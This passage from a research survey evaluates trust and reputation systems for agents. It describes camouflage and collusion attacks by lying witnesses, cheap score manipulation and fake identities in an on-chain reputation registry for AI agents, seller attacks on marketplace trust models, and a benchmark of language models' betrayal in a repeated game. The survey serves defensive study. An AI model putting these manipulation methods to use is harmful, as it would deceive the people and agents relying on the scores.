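Reports could also do harm early on. When half the witnesses lied and the agent had only ten past interactions with each, adding reports to its own experience temporarily made its estimates worse. The problem disappeared with 20 interactions. The liars were fairly easy to catch because they lied in the same way from the start. The sellers' cooperation rates were also fixed, an assumption that Teacy and colleagues call unsafe in many cases.

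### False praise, false blame and collusion

A report is false praise if it makes an opponent look better than the witness's experience warrants, and false blame if it makes the opponent look worse. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Trust Systems* (Wang, 2017) gives an example of false praise from Taobao, a Chinese marketplace where some sellers bribe buyers to post good ratings backed by fake transactions. A seller's competitors have a motive to post false blame.

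Witnesses can also lie by exaggerating their true ratings. Yu and Singh, in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, model this with an exaggeration coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.3, a witness whose true rating is 0.5 reports 0.65 when exaggerating upward or 0.29 when exaggerating downward. Such reports are harder to catch than reports that reverse the true rating because they are closer to the truth.

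Witnesses collude when they coordinate their reports with one another or with the opponent. They may even be the same person, since one person can often create many identities. Collusion defeats any method that assumes most reports are accurate. Teacy and colleagues point out that liars may be the only witnesses available if no honest agent has yet met the opponent.

TRAVOS doesn't assume an honest majority, but fake identities can still outweigh an honest witness. In the example above, 18 new witnesses, each claiming 9 cooperations in 10 moves, would bring the score back to 0.5. Twelve would be enough if each claimed 9,000 cooperations in 10,000 moves. The agent would then cooperate and lose, and the accuracy of each of these witnesses would fall from 0.2 to 0.04. The attacker would need new identities to repeat the attack, which is an obstacle only if identities are hard to obtain.

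### Witnesses that tell the truth until trusted

A witness can also report truthfully until the agent trusts it and then lie, which researchers call a camouflage attack. This works for the same reason that an opponent can earn a high trust score and then defect. To discount witnesses by their record, the agent must keep a trust score for each one, and these scores have the same faults as its scores for opponents.

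Suppose an agent meets an opponent that always defects, and the agent's only witness is the opponent's accomplice. The witness has given accurate, favorable reports about other opponents, which went on to cooperate 95% of the time. It now vouches for this opponent before every round. The table shows how many times a TRAVOS agent with a threshold of 0.5 cooperates before it stops. Without a witness, it would cooperate once.

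| Earlier truthful reports | Losses if the witness claims 9 cooperations in 10 | Losses if it claims 9,000 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 15 |

TRAVOS limits the damage fairly well when a witness starts lying after a short honest record. After a longer record, the witness can lie much more before losing influence, because TRAVOS estimates accuracy from Beta distribution counts that give old reports full weight. Forgetting old reports would make TRAVOS react to the lies sooner, but honest witnesses would then lose influence more easily after a run of bad luck.

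A witness may also give up less than an opponent does to build a record. In Axelrod's game, an opponent gives up 2 points each time it cooperates with a cooperator instead of defecting. A witness only has to describe what it saw. The agent could ask other witnesses whether this one is reliable, but it would then have to assess them as well.

Yu and Singh's method doesn't reward a long honest record. Every witness starts with a weight of 1, and telling the truth can't raise it above that. After each report, the agent compares the report with its own later rating and, in one version, multiplies the weight by 1 minus half the error. Two lies with an error of 0.9 each therefore cut the weight to 0.30, however many times the witness told the truth before. The drawback is that a new identity has as much influence as a witness with a perfect record. TRAVOS is more cautious with newcomers, which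 is also why a witness can gain by building up a record before it lies.

### How much information camouflage destroys

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, asked whether camouflage is the most harmful strategy for a dishonest witness. They counted a report as more harmful the less information it gives its recipient about what the witness observed. If an opponent was equally likely to have cooperated or defected, a report known to be true provides one bit of information, and a report made by tossing a coin provides none. A report from a witness known to always lie also provides one bit, because the recipient can reverse it.

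In their model, each witness is honest with probability p and otherwise an attacker, which can vary its probability of telling the truth based on its earlier reports. The calculation assumes that the recipient knows p and the attackers' strategy. The table applies the model's formulas to ten reports from one witness, with p = 0.5 and a recipient that can check each report afterwards.

| Attacker's strategy | Information left, out of 10 bits |
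|---|---|
| Tell the truth five times, then always lie | 9.0 |
| Always lie | 9.0 |
| Most harmful strategy | 4.0 |

An attacker that camouflages itself by telling the truth before it lies deprives the recipient of only one bit of information, no matter when it starts lying. The first lie identifies the attacker, and every later lie is then as informative as the truth. The most harmful attacker reports almost at random. It tells the truth slightly less than half the time at first, and it lies in its tenth report if the first nine were all true. Its reports carry almost no information, but the recipient gradually recognizes the honest witnesses and can still learn from them. Attackers can destroy all the information in ten reports only if at most one witness in 1,024 is honest.

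Recipients that can never check a report are much easier to mislead. When p = 0.5, attackers who always lie make reports worthless to these recipients. Telling the truth first would only help the recipients, because they can't recognize honesty and so never come to trust an attacker more. For recipients whose checks are sometimes wrong, Wang and colleagues found numerically that the most harmful attackers also lie more than half the time from the start.

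The finding that camouflage is far from the most harmful attack depends on measuring harm as lost information. A witness that tells the truth about 99 small deals and lies about one large deal destroys little information but may cost the agent a lot of money. The model also assumes yes-or-no reports about independent opponents that are equally likely to be good or bad, and it treats witnesses separately, which leaves out collusion. TRAVOS discards a consistent liar's reports, whereas an ideal recipient would reverse them. The result therefore shows that reports can remain useful under the worst attack, but a particular trust system may be unable to use them.

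Wang's thesis concludes that the attacks researchers commonly study are too weak to stress-test a trust system. It also finds that tracking witnesses individually makes a system more robust than grouping them, which supports that part of TRAVOS's design.

### An open registry for AI agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a public reputation system already in use. The protocol lets AI agents from different organizations register an identity and receive feedback on a blockchain. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and on the BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains a few days later. Any account except those of an agent's owner and authorized operators can post feedback about the agent, without paying a deposit or having dealt with the agent.

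The registry has no official score. Its summary function averages feedback from the reviewers and categories the user selects. Xiong and colleagues collected all feedback up to 13 May 2026 and analyzed the simplest score, the mean over all reviewers and categories. According to the protocol's specification, fake identities can distort this mean, so users should select reviewers. But the systems envisaged in the specification for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

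A single record can move the mean to almost any value because the registry doesn't restrict feedback to a fixed scale. If an agent has n records with a mean of m, one more record of (n + 1)t − nm moves the mean to t. An agent with four records averaging 60 needs a single record of 210 to reach 90. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one record of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to 0.

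Capping values at 100 would help only somewhat. The agent with four records would then need 12 perfect ratings to reach 90. But most agents had few records, and among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more perfect rating. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

Xiong and colleagues used transaction receipts to measure the cost of posting feedback. The median was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. These were also the median costs of moving a score across a threshold of 90. They chose the threshold themselves and calculated the costs of crossing it from fees and existing ratings, without staging attacks.

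To estimate what an attacker might gain, they added up payments to agents on Base made through x402, a protocol for automated payments. The median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. This comparison needs several caveats:

- Several agents may share a wallet, and some payments pass through a common escrow account. The study counted only payments to a wallet that a single agent had declared at the time, so it missed some income.
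- An x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorized transfer of the same kind. Some of the payments counted may therefore have had nothing to do with x402.
- The median covers only agents with at least one countable payment, and most registered agents were not functioning services.
- Past income is not the same as the profit from changing a score. The study did not establish that buyers relied on the unfiltered mean or lost money because of it.

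The low cost of an attack doesn't depend on these payment estimates, but the ratio of 259 does.

Because of the same attribution problem, Xiong and colleagues could not directly check whether reviewers had paid the agents they rated. They instead checked whether each reviewer on Base had sent any transfer of the kind x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. So at most 5.1% of the feedback could have been backed by an x402 payment, though the other reviewers may have used a free service or paid in another way.

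The study also looked for fake identities by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account. It flagged groups with a common source, which included 90.6% of reviewers on Base. That figure may overstate the number of fake identities, because an exchange that funds many unrelated customers from one account could trigger the same flag. Some individual patterns are stronger evidence. For example, one operator on Base funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those accounts were never active again. Removing all flagged feedback left 86.8% of rated agents on Base with no feedback.

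### Speed against cost of manipulation

The table compares the three sources of evidence for an agent facing an opponent that always defects.

| Evidence | When it can warn the agent | What an attacker needs to gain trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private experience, Beta rule with a threshold of 0.5 | After the first loss | About one real cooperation with the agent for each defection |
| Reports filtered by TRAVOS | Before the first meeting, if the agent has already checked the witnesses | A witness with an honest record, or enough new identities to outweigh honest witnesses |
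| Unfiltered mean in an open registry | Before the first meeting, with no need to know the reviewers | Often one feedback record, at a median cost of $0.0027 on Base |

An agent can consult an open score quickly because it doesn't have to know anything about the reviewers, but this also makes the score easy to manipulate. Filtering reports makes manipulation harder but requires experience, because the agent can check a witness only by dealing with opponents the witness has described and comparing the results with the reports. An agent in a long series of matches can do this easily, though it also needs reports less. A buyer who deals with most sellers only once depends heavily on reports and can check few of the reviewers.

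## Why average payoff hides the damage

Researchers usually compare trust rules by average payoff over a set of test opponents. The argument against relying on that figure has three premises:

1. In an average, a loss counts in proportion to the share of test opponents that cause it.
2. The tester chooses that share.
3. Once in use, the agent may meet those opponents in a different proportion.

So an agent with a high average payoff may still lose heavily in use.

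In the match against Prober described earlier, the agent with an update rate of 0.1 got 24 points over 25 rounds, and the one with a rate of 0.3 got 74. If Prober is one of 50 opponents and the two agents do equally well against the other 49, their averages differ by only 1 point. The choice of opponents can also reverse the ranking. Against an honest opponent that defected once by mistake, the slower agent did better by 12 points. In a test with five such opponents for every Prober, the slower agent has the higher average, even though it is the one Prober exploits.

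The first premise is arithmetic, and the second holds for any tournament whose organizer picks the programs. Only the third is open to much dispute, because an operator sometimes knows which opponents the agent will face.

### Five trust rules against 47 opponents

Babashov and Gini ran a tournament that puts the argument to the test. Five agents each played 25 rounds against each of 47 opponents, and the whole tournament ran with five random seeds. The agents chose moves in the same way but formed their trust scores differently:

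- Personal Trust uses a moving average of the agent's own experience.
- TRAVOS-like combines the agent's own experience with witness reports, weighted by each witness's credibility.
- Hearsay uses witness reports alone.
- Bayesian Type estimates whether the opponent is a cooperator, a reciprocator or a defector.
- Adversarial sends false reports to other agents. Babashov and Gini also describe it as a defensive player that tends not to cooperate.

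The table gives the mean number of points per match.

| Opponents (inferred number) | TRAVOS-like and Hearsay | Personal Trust | Bayesian Type | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic (16) | 66.0 | 66.0 | 51.4 | 40.2 |
| Stochastic (7) | 54.8 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 44.6 |
| Probing (5) | 50.4 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 46.8 |
| Deceptive (6) | 56.6 | 55.3 | 57.4 | 49.4 |
| Evolutionary and group-aware (13) | 72.7 | 72.7 | 60.7 | 49.2 |
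| All 47 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 53.6 | 45.2 |
| Probing and deceptive together (11) | 53.8 | 45.3 | 47.2 | 48.2 |

Babashov and Gini don't give the size of each group, so the numbers in brackets are inferred. With these sizes, the group means reproduce every agent's overall mean and its score on the combined subset, to within rounding.

Of the five rules, Personal Trust ranks third on average payoff, close behind the two tied leaders, but last against the probing and deceptive opponents. Adversarial ranks last on average but beats both Personal Trust and Bayesian Type on that subset. Personal Trust's low score there comes almost entirely from the probing opponents. Against the deceptive ones, Personal Trust is only about 2 points behind the best rule.

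Personal Trust scores 17.2 points, or about a third, less than TRAVOS-like against probing opponents. These opponents make up 5/47 of the test, so they account for 17.2 × 5/47, or about 1.8 points, of the 1.9-point (3%) difference between the overall averages. Someone who saw only the averages would reasonably conclude that the two rules were about equally good.

Many of the other opponents don't help to compare these two rules. The deterministic and evolutionary groups contain 29 of the 47 opponents, and the two rules have the same mean in each group.

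The next table recalculates the averages for different shares of probing opponents, keeping the other groups in their original proportions.

| Share of probing opponents | TRAVOS-like | Personal Trust | Adversarial | Personal Trust's shortfall against TRAVOS-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (as tested) | 63.3 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 61.2 | 56.9 | 45.5 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 57.6 | 49.0 | 45.9 | 8.7 |
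| 75% | 54.0 | 41.1 | 46.4 | 12.9 |

The shortfall more than doubles when a quarter of opponents are probing. But Personal Trust falls behind Adversarial only when more than about 59% of opponents are probing, so most operators would still be right to prefer it to Adversarial.

Babashov and Gini also report the variance of each agent's scores across opponents, but variance is a poor guide to exploitation because unusually high scores raise it as much as unusually low ones. Personal Trust's variance is 602, compared with 488 for TRAVOS-like. Bayesian Type has twice the variance of Personal Trust, yet it does slightly better on the subset.

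### A payoff table that penalizes distrust

The payoffs make these results harder to interpret. The game in this tournament is Chicken, because players get −1 for mutual defection, less than the 0 they get for cooperating with a defector.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. The best reply to an opponent who will certainly not swerve is therefore to swerve, which in the tournament means cooperating with an opponent that will certainly defect.

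In this tournament, if an opponent defects in all 25 rounds, an agent that always cooperates gets 0 points, while one that notices after two rounds and then defects gets −23. With Axelrod's payoffs, the same two agents would get 0 and 23. So an agent whose trust score correctly falls can get a lower payoff here than one that never notices the exploitation.

Against Prober, these payoffs change the slower agent's 24 points to −12, because it spends the last 18 rounds in mutual defection. It would have got 6 points if it had kept cooperating throughout. The faster agent still gets 74, because it and Prober never defect in the same round. A low score against probing opponents could therefore mean that the agent failed to deter them, or that it rightly stopped trusting them and then lost points through mutual defection, and the published group means don't separate these two cases.

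In this match, the faster agent outscores the slower one by 86 points. By coincidence, TRAVOS-like also outscored Personal Trust by a total of 86 points over the five probing opponents (5 × 17.2). The match shows that a single opponent could have caused that gap, but it is no evidence that Prober did, because Babashov and Gini publish neither their update rates nor each opponent's results.

### Did slow or miscalibrated trust cause the reversal?

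Babashov and Gini attribute results like this to slow or miscalibrated trust. This is plausible, but their tournament provides little evidence for or against it, because they publish no record of how the trust scores changed during the matches. Without that record, nobody can tell whether Personal Trust's scores lagged, settled at the wrong value, or were accurate but badly used.

They also acknowledge that they have not run ablations (repeat tests with one component removed). Without a version of the agent that ignores trust, the tournament can't show how much trust scores affected the payoffs.

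The tie between TRAVOS-like and Hearsay adds to this doubt. Their overall means, their variances and their means in every group agree to three decimal places. But TRAVOS-like uses the agent's own experience and Hearsay does not, so the two should sometimes give an opponent different scores. Witness reports may have dominated both scores, the scores may have had too little influence to change many moves, or there may be a programming error.

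Hearsay's results suggest another explanation for the gap. Hearsay ignores its own experience, so it can't have beaten Personal Trust by learning faster from that experience. Babashov and Gini suggest that witness evidence helped because it was available before the agent had met the opponent. If so, Personal Trust lost because it had less information, and it could have lost even with an excellent update rule. Hearsay also used a neural network to pass trust estimates between connected agents, and the missing ablations would have isolated the effect of this difference.

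The subset is also small, with only 11 opponents. The appendix describes just five programs under "Probing and Deceptive" and doesn't specify which are probing and which are deceptive.

The significance tests are also inconclusive. Babashov and Gini used Welch's t-test, which treats the scores of two agents as independent samples, although all the agents met the same 47 opponents. Large differences between opponents then hide differences between agents. Babashov and Gini acknowledge that the samples are correlated. Only three of their ten comparisons were significant after correction, all of them against Adversarial, and none concerned the subset.

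A paired test, which compares two agents opponent by opponent, would suit this design better. For TRAVOS-like against Personal Trust over all 47 opponents, the reported Welch statistic was 0.4. The published means limit what a paired test could find for the same comparison. If every opponent in a group contributed equally to that group's gap, the paired t-statistic would be about 2.5, which is significant at the 5% level before any correction. If one probing opponent accounted for all 86 points, it would be about 1.1, which is not significant.

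Despite these objections, the reversal in ranking still holds for this tournament. Personal Trust came third overall but last against the probing and deceptive opponents, and averaging shrank a gap of 17.2 points to less than 2. But the cause could be slow or miscalibrated trust, missing information, the payoffs of Chicken, or one unusual opponent.

### Payoff gained by exploiting others

Besides giving too little weight to certain losses, an average can mislead because it counts what the agent gains by exploiting others. A high total therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that cooperates well from one that exploits well, a problem Babashov and Gini call the scoring paradox.

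Gains of this kind can also hide losses. Suppose an agent plays 25 rounds against each of ten opponents, with Axelrod's payoffs. Eight opponents play Tit-for-Tat, one always cooperates and one always defects. An agent that plays Tit-for-Tat gets 75 points against each of the first nine and 24 against the defector, for an average of 69.9. A second agent always defects against the unconditional cooperator and always cooperates with everyone else. It gets 125 points against the cooperator and none against the defector, which exploits it in every round, but its average is higher, at 72.5.

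Something similar may have helped Adversarial on the subset. The five programs listed in the appendix include Bully, which defects after the other player cooperates and cooperates after the other player defects. An agent that always defects gets almost 5 points a round from Bully, so exploiting it could account for part of a fairly high score against "probing and deceptive" opponents.

Counting the matches in which an agent outscores its opponent would not solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament of 176 programs, run 50,000 times. None of the 15 highest-scoring programs was among the 15 that won the most matches. Defector, which always defects, won about 162 of its 175 matches because no opponent can outscore it, while Tit-for-Tat never won a match. Yet Defector scored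 too few points to reach the top 15.

Babashov and Gini recommend reporting the cooperation rate and the players' combined payoff (social welfare) alongside the agent's own payoff. In both versions of the game, switching from mutual cooperation to exploitation raises the agent's payoff from 3 to 5 but lowers the combined payoff from 6 to 5. Combined payoff exposes exploitation but doesn't show who exploited whom, so a tester would still need the agent's own results against each opponent.

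### Luck in the choice of opponents

An agent can also do well on average without exploiting anyone, because its opponents happen to suit it. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out that a program's success in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the other competitors as well as on the program.

Tit-for-Tat is the best-documented example. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the 63 programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-Tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate version of Tit-for-Tat that placed third in the original tournament, won 31%. Tit-for-Tat averaged 2.88 points a round and Borufsen's program averaged 2.86, so different random numbers could easily have given Axelrod a different winner.

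When Knight and colleagues added newer programs, they found that the original field had especially favored Tit-for-Tat, which was hard to displace as long as the original entries were the majority. In Harper and colleagues' tournament of 176 programs, Tit-for-Tat didn't win once in 50,000 repetitions. Match lengths also differed (five matches averaging 151 rounds in one case and 200 rounds in the other), but the change of opponents is the more likely reason for its poor result.

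The widest evidence on rankings comes from *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, in which Glynatsi and Knight (2020) analyzed 45,686 tournaments. In each trial, they drew between 3 and 195 programs at random from a library of 195 and ran the same group through four kinds of tournament: a standard one with a fixed number of rounds, one where noise sometimes flipped a player's move, one where each match ended at random, and one with both noise and random endings. The table shows the program with the best median finishing position in each kind of tournament, where 0 is first and 1 is last.

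| Kind of tournament | Best program | Median position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Evolved HMM 5 | 0.007 |
| Noisy | Grumpy | 0.140 |
| Random ending | Fortress4 | 0.013 |
| Noisy with random ending | Alternator | 0.304 |

Tit-for-Tat's median position in standard tournaments was 0.34. Glynatsi and Knight concluded that no program did well in more than one setting.

Some of these settings were extreme, with the chance of a flipped move and the chance of a match ending after each round both ranging up to 1. High ending chances made many matches very short, which favors defectors. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) capped both chances at 0.1 in its main analysis and still found no program that was best everywhere.

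More importantly, the four kinds of tournament used the same groups of programs, so the differences between the winners show only that rankings depend on the rules of the match. Whether rankings also depend on who else is playing has to be judged by how much a program's position varied within one kind of tournament as the other programs changed.

The results are partial evidence against the idea that a high average is luck. In standard tournaments, each of the top 15 programs had a median position of about 0.075 or better, even though opponents were chosen at random. But ten of the 15 came from work that had trained programs against this same library, so they mostly faced opponents used in that training. Glynatsi and colleagues found that winners of earlier tournaments, which were designed for other sets of opponents, were no longer among the top programs.

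Luck therefore seems to matter more when the kind of opponent changes than when an agent faces a new random sample of familiar opponents. Moving an agent from a simulated tournament to a real market changes the kind of opponent, so a good record against many simulated groups of opponents gives only limited assurance about how it will perform in the market.

Even a random sample of opponents can affect how agents compare when their scores are close. Babashov and Gini also scored their agents on groups of 30 opponents, where TRAVOS-like averaged 65.4 and Hearsay 63.1. The 2.3-point difference presumably comes from which opponents were in each group, since the two agents had matching results over all 47. It is larger than the 1.9 points that separated TRAVOS-like from Personal Trust in the full tournament.

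### Two recent tests that pool opponents

*In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proposes Emergent Trust Learning, an add-on for learning agents that keeps a trust value between −1 and 1. The value rises after favorable outcomes and falls after harmful ones, and each update also pulls it towards its own long-run average. That pull steadies the agent, but after a long period of cooperation it slows the response to a betrayal.

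Chen and colleagues tested Emergent Trust Learning in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using Axelrod's payoffs and matches of 500 rounds. The opponents included Tit-for-Tat, a random player, unconditional cooperators and defectors, and two programs that change their behavior after an initial phase. The main measure was the success rate, the share of matches in which a program averaged more than 2.5 points a round. Emergent Trust Learning had the highest rate across all opponents combined, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that opponents can't easily exploit its trust.

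The success rate is poorly suited to showing that. No agent can average more than 1 point per round against an opponent that always defects, so every agent fails that match, whether it stops cooperating after one round or never. If an opponent cooperates for m rounds and then always defects, an agent that responds after one defection gets 2m + 499 points, and one that never responds gets 3m. Success requires more than 1,250 points, so the first agent succeeds if m is at least 376, and the second if m is at least 417. Their results differ only when m is between 376 and 416. If m is 100, they average 1.4 and 0.6 points per round, and both fail.

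The measure also rewards needless defection. Against a player that cooperates at random half the time, always defecting averages 3 points and counts as a success, while Tit-for-Tat averages 2.25 and fails. Chen and colleagues describe their agent withdrawing trust from defectors after some early losses, which is desirable. Scores against each opponent would have supported that description much better than the pooled rate does.

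*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler average to compare six language models. Its Trust Game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that continues after each round with a fixed probability. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The main score is a model's average payoff per round over all its matches. Qwen3-max came first with 1.867 and GPT-5-mini second with 1.836. The other four models scored below Grim Trigger, a rule that cooperates until the opponent first defects and then always defects.

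These scores measure how well each model did against the others. If a model met the other five models and the two simple rules equally often, a change of 0.22 points a round against one of those seven opponents would close the gap between first and second place. The average also combines very different matches between the same two players. In a sample log, Gemini-3-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 played two 12-round matches. In one, they cooperated throughout and got 24 points each. In the other, they soon settled into mutual defection and got 1 and 5 points.

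Yue and colleagues acknowledge that payoff alone doesn't fully describe a model's behavior, and they find that the ranking changes with the expected length of a match. They also report each model's cooperation rate and its betrayal rate, which is how often it defects right after the opponent cooperates. The betrayal rate is a good check on whether a model earned its score by exploiting others. But neither rate measures how often others exploited the model, and none of the opponents was built to exploit it.

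### When an average is the right measure

If an operator knows which opponents the agent will meet and cares only about total payoff, rare losses should count for little, and the right measure is the average weighted by those opponents' actual shares. If probing opponents make up 5/47 of the total and the other groups appear as they did in the test, replacing Personal Trust with TRAVOS-like is worth 1.9 points a match. An operator who looked only at probing opponents might give up as many as 17.2 points for witness reports and end up with a lower total payoff.

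This reply seems right, and it is a reason to publish results for each group along with the average, so that operators can apply their own weights. The weights hardly matter when comparing Personal Trust with TRAVOS-like, because Personal Trust does better only against stochastic opponents, and only by 0.4 points. It would have the higher average only if stochastic opponents outnumbered probing ones by more than 43 to 1. The choice between Personal Trust and Adversarial depends much more on the mix of opponents.

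But the shares must also stay the same after the operator chooses an agent. Hostile opponents can often choose whom to deal with, and an agent that tolerates probing is a good choice for them. If their share rises from 11% to 25% as a result, Personal Trust's shortfall grows from 1.9 points to 4.4. Past shares are therefore a less reliable guide when opponents choose their partners.

The reply also holds only if gains elsewhere can make up for a loss. They can when the payoffs are points in a tournament, but a trader with limited funds may have to stop trading after one large betrayal, and so never meet the honest partners whose payments the average includes.

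## Testing trust on adversarial subsets

When a tester scores an agent separately against hostile opponents, the result depends on how the tester obtained those opponents, because the test can't show failures against opponents it leaves out.

### Three ways to build a subset

The simplest method is to test a trust model against known strategies, such as Prober and TESTER. Zhang (2012), in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, did this with dishonest witnesses. They lied constantly, told the truth before they started lying, or returned under new names, and in each case they were a minority or a majority of witnesses. None of the four trust models tested, including TRAVOS and the Beta reputation system, withstood all six attacks. A fixed list of attacks makes models easy to compare and can reveal failures, but it can't show that a model has no weakness, since the attack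 that would succeed may be missing from the list.

A tester who knows the update rule can also use it to write attacks. Examples include the con-man attack and an opponent that defects whenever its score would stay at or above 0.5. Such an attack usually shows why the rule is weak as well as exposing the weakness, but the tester has to think of it first. Agate, De Paola and colleagues automate a small part of this work in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Distributed Reputation Management Systems*. Their simulator varies the share of time a traitor misbehaves, in steps of 5%, and records the largest share at which the traitor's reputation never falls below 0.5.

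The third method is to search for the most damaging opponent. In Hazard and Singh's experiments, a rational opponent chooses in each round whether to do the other party a favor. Doing the favor lowers its immediate payoff but may improve its reputation. A program tries every sequence of favors and refusals and keeps the one with the highest total payoff for the opponent. Since the opponent values later payoffs less, the search covers only enough rounds to capture 95% of the total. If each round counts for 60% as much as the one before, that takes 6 decisions, or 64 sequences. At 90%, the highest value Hazard and Singh tested, it takes 29 decisions, or about 537 million sequences.

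Only an exhaustive search can show that no worse opponent exists, and its result holds only for the payoffs, number of rounds and moves in the model. For example, Hazard and Singh's opponents could not return under a new name, so their search couldn't find an attack that depends on changing names.

For longer matches, a tester can use optimization or reinforcement learning, in which a program plays against the agent many times and adjusts its moves to increase a reward. The agent can lose at least as much as it does to the most damaging attack the program finds. If the program finds no damaging attack, the agent may be robust, or the program may have searched badly.

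A search for weaknesses in trust should maximize the points an agent loses through misplaced trust, rather than minimize its total payoff. A program rewarded simply for lowering the payoff of the slower agent from the Prober match will discover constant defection, which leaves the agent with 21 points over 25 rounds, whereas Prober leaves it with 24. But an agent that knew its opponent could get 77 points against Prober and only 25 against a constant defector. The slower agent therefore loses 53 points to Prober through misplaced trust and 4 to the defector.

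### How simple attacks beat five marketplace systems

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, wrote attacks on five systems that their designers had proposed for online markets:

- Tran and Cohen's model, in which buyers learn only from their own purchases.
- The Beta reputation system, with reports from all buyers counted equally.
- TRAVOS, which discounts reports from witnesses that haven't yet proved accurate.
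- A model by Yu and Singh that keeps a separate measure of how much the buyer doesn't know.
- Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own earlier design. A seller must put up "trust units" in proportion to the value of each sale. It loses them if it cheats and gains more if it is honest.

The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third carried out the attack under test. All sellers charged the same price for a given product. A seller earned a quarter of the price on an honest sale and kept the full price when cheating, which meant shipping nothing. Buyers discovered the cheating 14 days later and, if the system used reports, always reported it truthfully to everyone else.

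The attacks used only ordinary offers and sales:

- Proliferation: the seller offers the same product through many accounts. Buyers choose at random between equally rated sellers, so a seller with nine accounts beats a rival with one account 90% of the time.
- Reputation lag: the seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then abandons its accounts and opens new ones.
- Re-entry: the seller only ever cheats, and replaces its accounts after a while. It advertises every product, including those it can't supply, which makes honest sellers harder for buyers to find.
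- Value imbalance: the seller is honest in small sales and cheats in large ones, while keeping its ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum.

The table shows the average attacker's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's profit in the same market. In the last column, each seller runs every attack except proliferation in parallel from different accounts.

| System | Random cheating | Proliferation | Reputation lag | Re-entry | Value imbalance | Combined |
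|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 332% | 139% | 5,573% | 146% | 6,765% |
| Beta | 63% | 307% | 59% | 229% | 126% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 318% | 74% | 310% | 225% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 492% | 270% | 263% | 200% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 521% | 101% | 292% | 35% | 578% |

The designers had missed the problem because they had usually tested their systems on sellers that behaved consistently or cheated at random, without basing any decision on earlier ones. Against such sellers, four of the five systems made honesty more profitable than cheating (first column).

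Testing with random cheats even gave the wrong ranking, since TRAVOS did slightly better than Beta against them but worse against every deliberate attack. Kerr and Cohen say this was probably because TRAVOS was slow to accept reports that were all true and because, once a buyer had enough experience of a seller, it ignored other buyers' warnings that the seller had begun to cheat. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAVOS, whose main purpose is to deal with witnesses that lie.

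The attackers didn't need to know which system they faced, because in the combined attack, accounts whose tactic failed sold little while the others made money. Kerr and Cohen chose plausible attack settings by hand, such as the number of honest days, and didn't tune them, so better attacks probably exist. They considered letting a learning algorithm choose the settings, but a running market offers few samples, profits fluctuate, and buyers keep changing their scores.

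Each percentage compares the attacker's profit with a figure that falls when the attack takes sales from honest sellers, so a result of 5,573% may reflect a collapse in honest sales as much as high profits from cheating. The results come from one run per system, though Kerr and Cohen found little variation between runs. The table covers only days 501 to 1,000 and leaves out the reputation lag attack's initial success against Beta and TRAVOS, which came before buyers had found reliable sellers.

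Unlike most of the attacks, value imbalance doesn't depend on free new accounts, yet it still earned more than honest selling in every system except Basic Trunits, which takes the size of each sale into account. It is therefore the clearest evidence of a fault in the scores themselves.

Kerr and Cohen describe their evidence as existential, meaning a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't prove there is none. The 35% for Basic Trunits therefore shows only that one version of one attack failed.

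### A procedure that two testers would carry out alike

Small differences in definition can change a test's result. Agate and colleagues describe their measure for traitors as the share of time a traitor can misbehave without losing its reputation, but their formula puts the rounds of good behavior in the numerator. A tester who followed the formula would rate a system as more vulnerable the more often it forced traitors to behave well.

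The following procedure leaves less to interpretation:

1. Before any agent plays, publish the opponents' programs, the payoffs, the match lengths, the random seeds, and each agent's starting score and trust threshold.
2. Assign opponents to subsets by a written rule, using trial matches against a fixed reference agent. For example, an opponent is probing if it later defects more often when the reference agent ignores its first defection than when the agent retaliates once. Prober meets this condition, and a Tit-for-Tat player that slips doesn't.
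3. In every round, log the trust score before the moves, then both moves and both payoffs.
4. Report the four measures in the table for each subset they apply to, along with the average payoff.
5. Repeat the test with longer matches and with a different update rate.

| Measure | Calculation | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Subset calibration error | Mean trust score minus cooperation rate | Calculate it separately before and after a change in conduct |
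| Detection delay | Interactions from the change until the score falls below the threshold | List opponents that the agent never detects, since dropping them makes a slow agent look fast |
| Loss against an informed agent | Highest total available to an agent that knows the opponent's program and the match length, minus the actual total | Use it only for hostile opponents, because an informed agent would also exploit a harmless one |
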